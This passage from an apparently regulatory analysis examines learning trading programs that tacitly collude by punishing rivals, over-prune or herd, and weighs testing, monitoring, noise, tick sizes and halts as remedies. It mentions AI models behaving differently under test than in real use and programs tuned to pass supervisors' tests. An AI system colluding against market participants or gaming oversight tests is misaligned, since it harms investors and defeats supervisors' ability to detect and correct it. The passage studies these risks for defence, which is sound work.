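| Forced-deviation tests | Can reveal it | Can reveal it if testers also check whether larger orders pay | Need a different test, in which many programs face the same shock |
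| Hiding past prices from programs | Removes it in simulations | Little direct effect | May reduce selling in response to earlier falls |
| More random trading | Weakens it | Strengthens it | Little effect |
| Better exploration | May leave it intact | Corrects it | Uncertain |
| Variety among models | May weaken it | Little effect | Reduces it if risk limits also differ |
| Smaller price steps | May make it easier | Little effect | Little effect |
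| Monitoring of orders | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal similar positions |
| Trading halts | Little effect | Little effect | Can interrupt it |

### Testing programs before they trade

Hall called for firms to test trading programs in simulated markets with several learning agents, and to search for hidden goals that could make a shock worse. Tran and Yu's forced-deviation tests could be run in such a simulation, and could show a reaction that noise would hide in a live market.

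Two measurements would separate the main causes of restraint. The tester first checks whether a larger order would earn more if rivals kept to their usual behaviour, then checks again with rivals free to react.

| Does a larger order pay if rivals do not react? | Does it still pay once they react? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Competition |
| Yes | No | Punishment |
| Yes | Yes | Over-pruning or a fixed rule |

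Koulouris and Campajola made both measurements in their second study, and the sellers' results fell in the middle row. A supervisor's test would also have to vary the size and length of the departure, because a program might ignore one large order but react to five.

The choice of rivals matters just as much. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that pricing programs stopped colluding when they met unfamiliar rivals, so testing a program against copies of itself could wrongly suggest that it will collude in the market. A test against simple scripted traders could miss reactions that only another learning program would provoke. The most realistic test would use programs from several competing firms, which only a supervisor could reasonably arrange.

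The supervisor would have to keep the results from the firms. If each firm learned how its rivals' programs respond to a large order, the firms would know more about one another than they could learn from an anonymous market, which would make restraint easier. Firms should also avoid training their programs together in the shared simulation, since Dou and colleagues' programs learned restraint in that kind of setting.

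Passing a test once does not guarantee that a program will behave the same way in the market. Hall recommended continued testing because a program can forget what it learned or change in response to other agents. Breeden cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A firm could also tune its program to the test, especially if the supervisor always used the same departure.

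The Bank of England's simulation project uses agents built on language models, and Breeden wants to study whether they herd. With little extra work, the project could also force one agent to deviate from its usual strategy and test whether the others punish it. It should then also include reinforcement learners, because the evidence for punishment in trading comes from them.

If a program fails, its owner could keep the part that forecasts an asset's value and replace the part that places orders. Hall understood that firms already did something like this, using deep learning to find trading signals and more traditional programs to act on them. An ordering rule that ignores past prices cannot punish anyone, but it would adapt less well to market changes.

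### Changing a program's goal

Breeden suggested that an agent's objective could include public policy goals as well as profit. In the Kyle market, one way to do this would be to subtract part of the loss suffered by whoever takes the other side of the informed traders' orders. Let g be the share of that loss the program counts. With two traders, λ = 1 and a gap of 1, the Nash order becomes

x = (1 − g)/(3 − 4g)

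At g = 0.25, each trader orders 0.375 instead of 0.333, and the price closes three quarters of the gap instead of two thirds. Each trader's profit falls by about 16%.

If only one trader adopts this goal, it orders 0.40 and its rival cuts back to 0.30. The first trader's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.120, while the rival's falls to 0.090. A firm might therefore accept the goal willingly, provided its rival was free to adjust and did not adopt it too.

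However, the new goal would not rule out punishment. For any g below 0.5, two programs with the same goal still do best together by closing only half the gap, as a cartel would. At g = 0.5 that shared interest disappears, but the Nash price then equals the asset's value, so the traders make no profit and would have no reason to pay for research.

Hall's related proposal is to train programs on the regulators' rule book. This could discourage them from manipulating prices, but it would do less to prevent restraint that programs learned independently, because existing rules probably do not prohibit it.

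### Hiding past prices

The best evidence for any remedy against punishment comes from experiments by Dou and colleagues and by Koulouris and Campajola, in which programs that could not see past prices traded at or near the Nash outcome. Both studies changed more than the programs' ability to punish, so the effect of removing that ability could be smaller than these results suggest.

A rule against using past prices would be hard to write, because a program can work them out from other inputs. Suppose a program in a cartel bought 1/4 of a unit of an asset that turned out to be worth 1 more than its average. A profit of 0.125 would mean the price had risen by 0.5, while a profit of 0.094 would mean it had risen by 0.625. In the second case, if the market was quiet, the program could infer that its rival bought 3/8. The rule would therefore have to cover the program's own past profits too.

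It would also take away information that programs use for ordinary purposes, such as estimating volatility or price impact. A firm could have a separate program make those estimates from past prices and pass on only the results, but an estimate updated after every round could still reveal that a rival had traded more.

The alternative is to hide past prices from everyone, for instance by delaying their publication, but this could cost investors far more than restraint does. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006) estimates that when the US began publishing the prices of corporate bond trades in 2002, trading costs fell by about half for the bonds covered.

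Transparency can also help competitors coordinate. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year and attributes the rise to weaker competition. The Danish figures named the firms, but published trade prices usually don't name the traders. Withholding names can therefore make punishment harder while keeping prices public, and most exchanges already do it.

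### Noise and better learning

More random trading would make price triggers less reliable, and creating enough of it would be cheap. In Dou and colleagues' quiet market, random orders with a standard deviation of 10 would add enough noise that punishment would no longer be the main cause of restraint. These orders would lose only about 0.2 per round, while restraint earns the two programs about 10 extra.

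But somebody would have to place the orders that add noise, and too many of them would bring the restraint back through over-pruning. A supervisor would have to keep noise within a middle range, which it could not find without knowing how each program learns. Even within that range, the simulations show less restraint but not necessarily full competition.

Better exploration attacks over-pruning directly. When Tran and Yu let their Q-learners update the estimates for orders they had not placed, restraint in the noisy market vanished. If a trader knows λ, it can calculate what a different order x′ would have earned in the round just finished:

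(v − p − λ(x′ − x))x′

Here x is the order the trader placed and p is the resulting price. If a trader and its rival each bought 1/4, the trader can work out that buying 3/8 would have earned it 0.141 instead of 0.125. It no longer needs to place the larger order many times to learn this.

A program can also keep retrying orders it has abandoned. In the simple model, a trader at the Nash outcome who tries 1/4 instead of 1/3 loses about 6% of that round's profit, so doing this in one round out of a hundred lowers overall profit by only about 0.06%. In a live market, however, noise could make learning from such rare trials very slow.

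Firms have their own reason to improve how their trading programs learn, because the first to correct an over-cautious program earns more. Supervisors may only need to explain the error and ask firms to look for it. Once every firm has corrected it, competition removes the extra profit, but no firm can earn more by reverting on its own.

A supervisor who required better exploration everywhere could solve the problem in noisy markets but leave it unchanged in quiet ones, because accurate learning does not stop AI traders from punishing one another.

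### Variety among models

Variety mainly helps against herding. Suppose ten funds each sell one unit on average in a crisis, with a standard deviation of one unit. The standard deviation of their total sales is about 3.2 units if the funds' sales vary independently, and 10 if they vary identically. Reducing the correlation from 1 to 0.5 lowers it only to 7.4, so a little variety helps less than one might expect.

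Different models can still sell at the same time if they have the same loss limit. Hall pointed to flash crashes, in which similar risk controls caused high-frequency traders' selling to trigger more selling. Rules on variety would have to cover when programs must cut their positions as well as how they forecast prices. But looser limits would let a faulty program lose more before it stopped.

Traders with different information gain less from restraint, and different learning methods might make it harder for programs to settle on the same punishment. But over-pruning doesn't require programs to be similar, because each one makes the mistake on its own.

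Firms also have little reason to keep their trading programs different. When Dou and colleagues let two programs choose their own learning speeds, both chose the same speed in nearly every session. Hall expected something similar in real markets. He thought new AI models might make trading more varied at first, but once firms agreed on the best design, nobody would want to pay for another. A supervisor could limit how many firms rely on one supplier, but some firms would then have to use a worse model.

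### Price steps and new competitors

Exchanges set a tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. The tick size affects dealers, who compete by quoting better prices, more directly than it affects the informed traders in the Kyle market.

Suppose two dealers charge a margin of m over their cost and split the customers equally, so each earns an average of m/2 per customer. A dealer who cuts its price by one tick, t, wins every customer and earns m − t on each. Undercutting therefore raises its profit only if m is more than 2t. With a tick of 10 cents, the dealers can keep a margin of up to 20 cents without punishing undercutting, while a tick of one cent lowers that limit to two cents.

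Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, reached a similar conclusion about learning algorithms that act as dealers. They found that a large tick obstructs competition, while a smaller one lowers trading costs but makes the algorithms take longer to settle.

A smaller tick could have the opposite effect on informed traders who hold back. With a gap of $1 between price and value, a trader who breaks the cartel moves the price by an extra 12.5 cents. Rivals can easily see this if prices move in one-cent steps, but a 50-cent tick would often hide it. One tick size is therefore unlikely to weaken both kinds of restraint, and a very coarse tick would make ordinary trading more expensive.

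Letting in new competitors works against restraint, whatever its cause. In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring NASDAQ dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (Barclay, Christie, Harris and colleagues, 1999) found that spreads fell sharply. The equivalent for informed traders would be wider access to the data and fast connections that only a few firms can now afford. But if the newcomers bought the same data and models, they could add to herding.

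### Monitoring trading data

Supervisors can see information that traders cannot. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to include in their trade reports a code for the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision. But fund managers generally do not file these reports, so a hedge fund may appear only as a broker's client, with no code for its algorithm.

A supervisor with records that identify traders can look at each trader's orders separately, which largely removes the problem that noise creates for rivals. But the records don't include the trader's forecast. For an option close to expiry, the supervisor can use the value at expiry as a rough substitute. A long-lived share has no such value, so a small order may mean that the trader was holding back or only that its forecast was modest.

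The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). This would help with programs that trade erratically. It is unlikely to uncover programs that hold back to protect one another's profits, because their firms see steady profits and have no incident to report.

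Supervisors would have to look for restraint themselves, for example by checking how programs trade after an index fund's purchase moves the price. This could produce false alarms, and publishing detailed results could help traders monitor one another. Hall told Members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank would normally take a concern first to the firms involved and then to regulators, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That order makes sense for a fault inside one firm, but if several firms benefit from the same restraint, warning them first could give them time to change their programs before anyone collected the evidence.

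### Stopping the market

Breeden asked whether markets with AI agents need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. Many markets already have such rules. In the US, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

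A pause can break a chain of automatic selling. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a safeguard stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. But many automated traders had also paused on their own, which left few buyers for individual shares, and some shares sold for a cent. A switch that turned off every AI trading program at once could create a similar shortage of buyers.

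Investors may also rush to sell before a halt begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% move. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows in a model that a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit and more likely to reach it.

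Halts do almost nothing about restraint, which makes prices move too little. Even when two traders punish each other with Nash orders, the price does not reach the asset's value. Switching off one trader would not make prices more accurate either, because the other would eventually order as much as the two had together.
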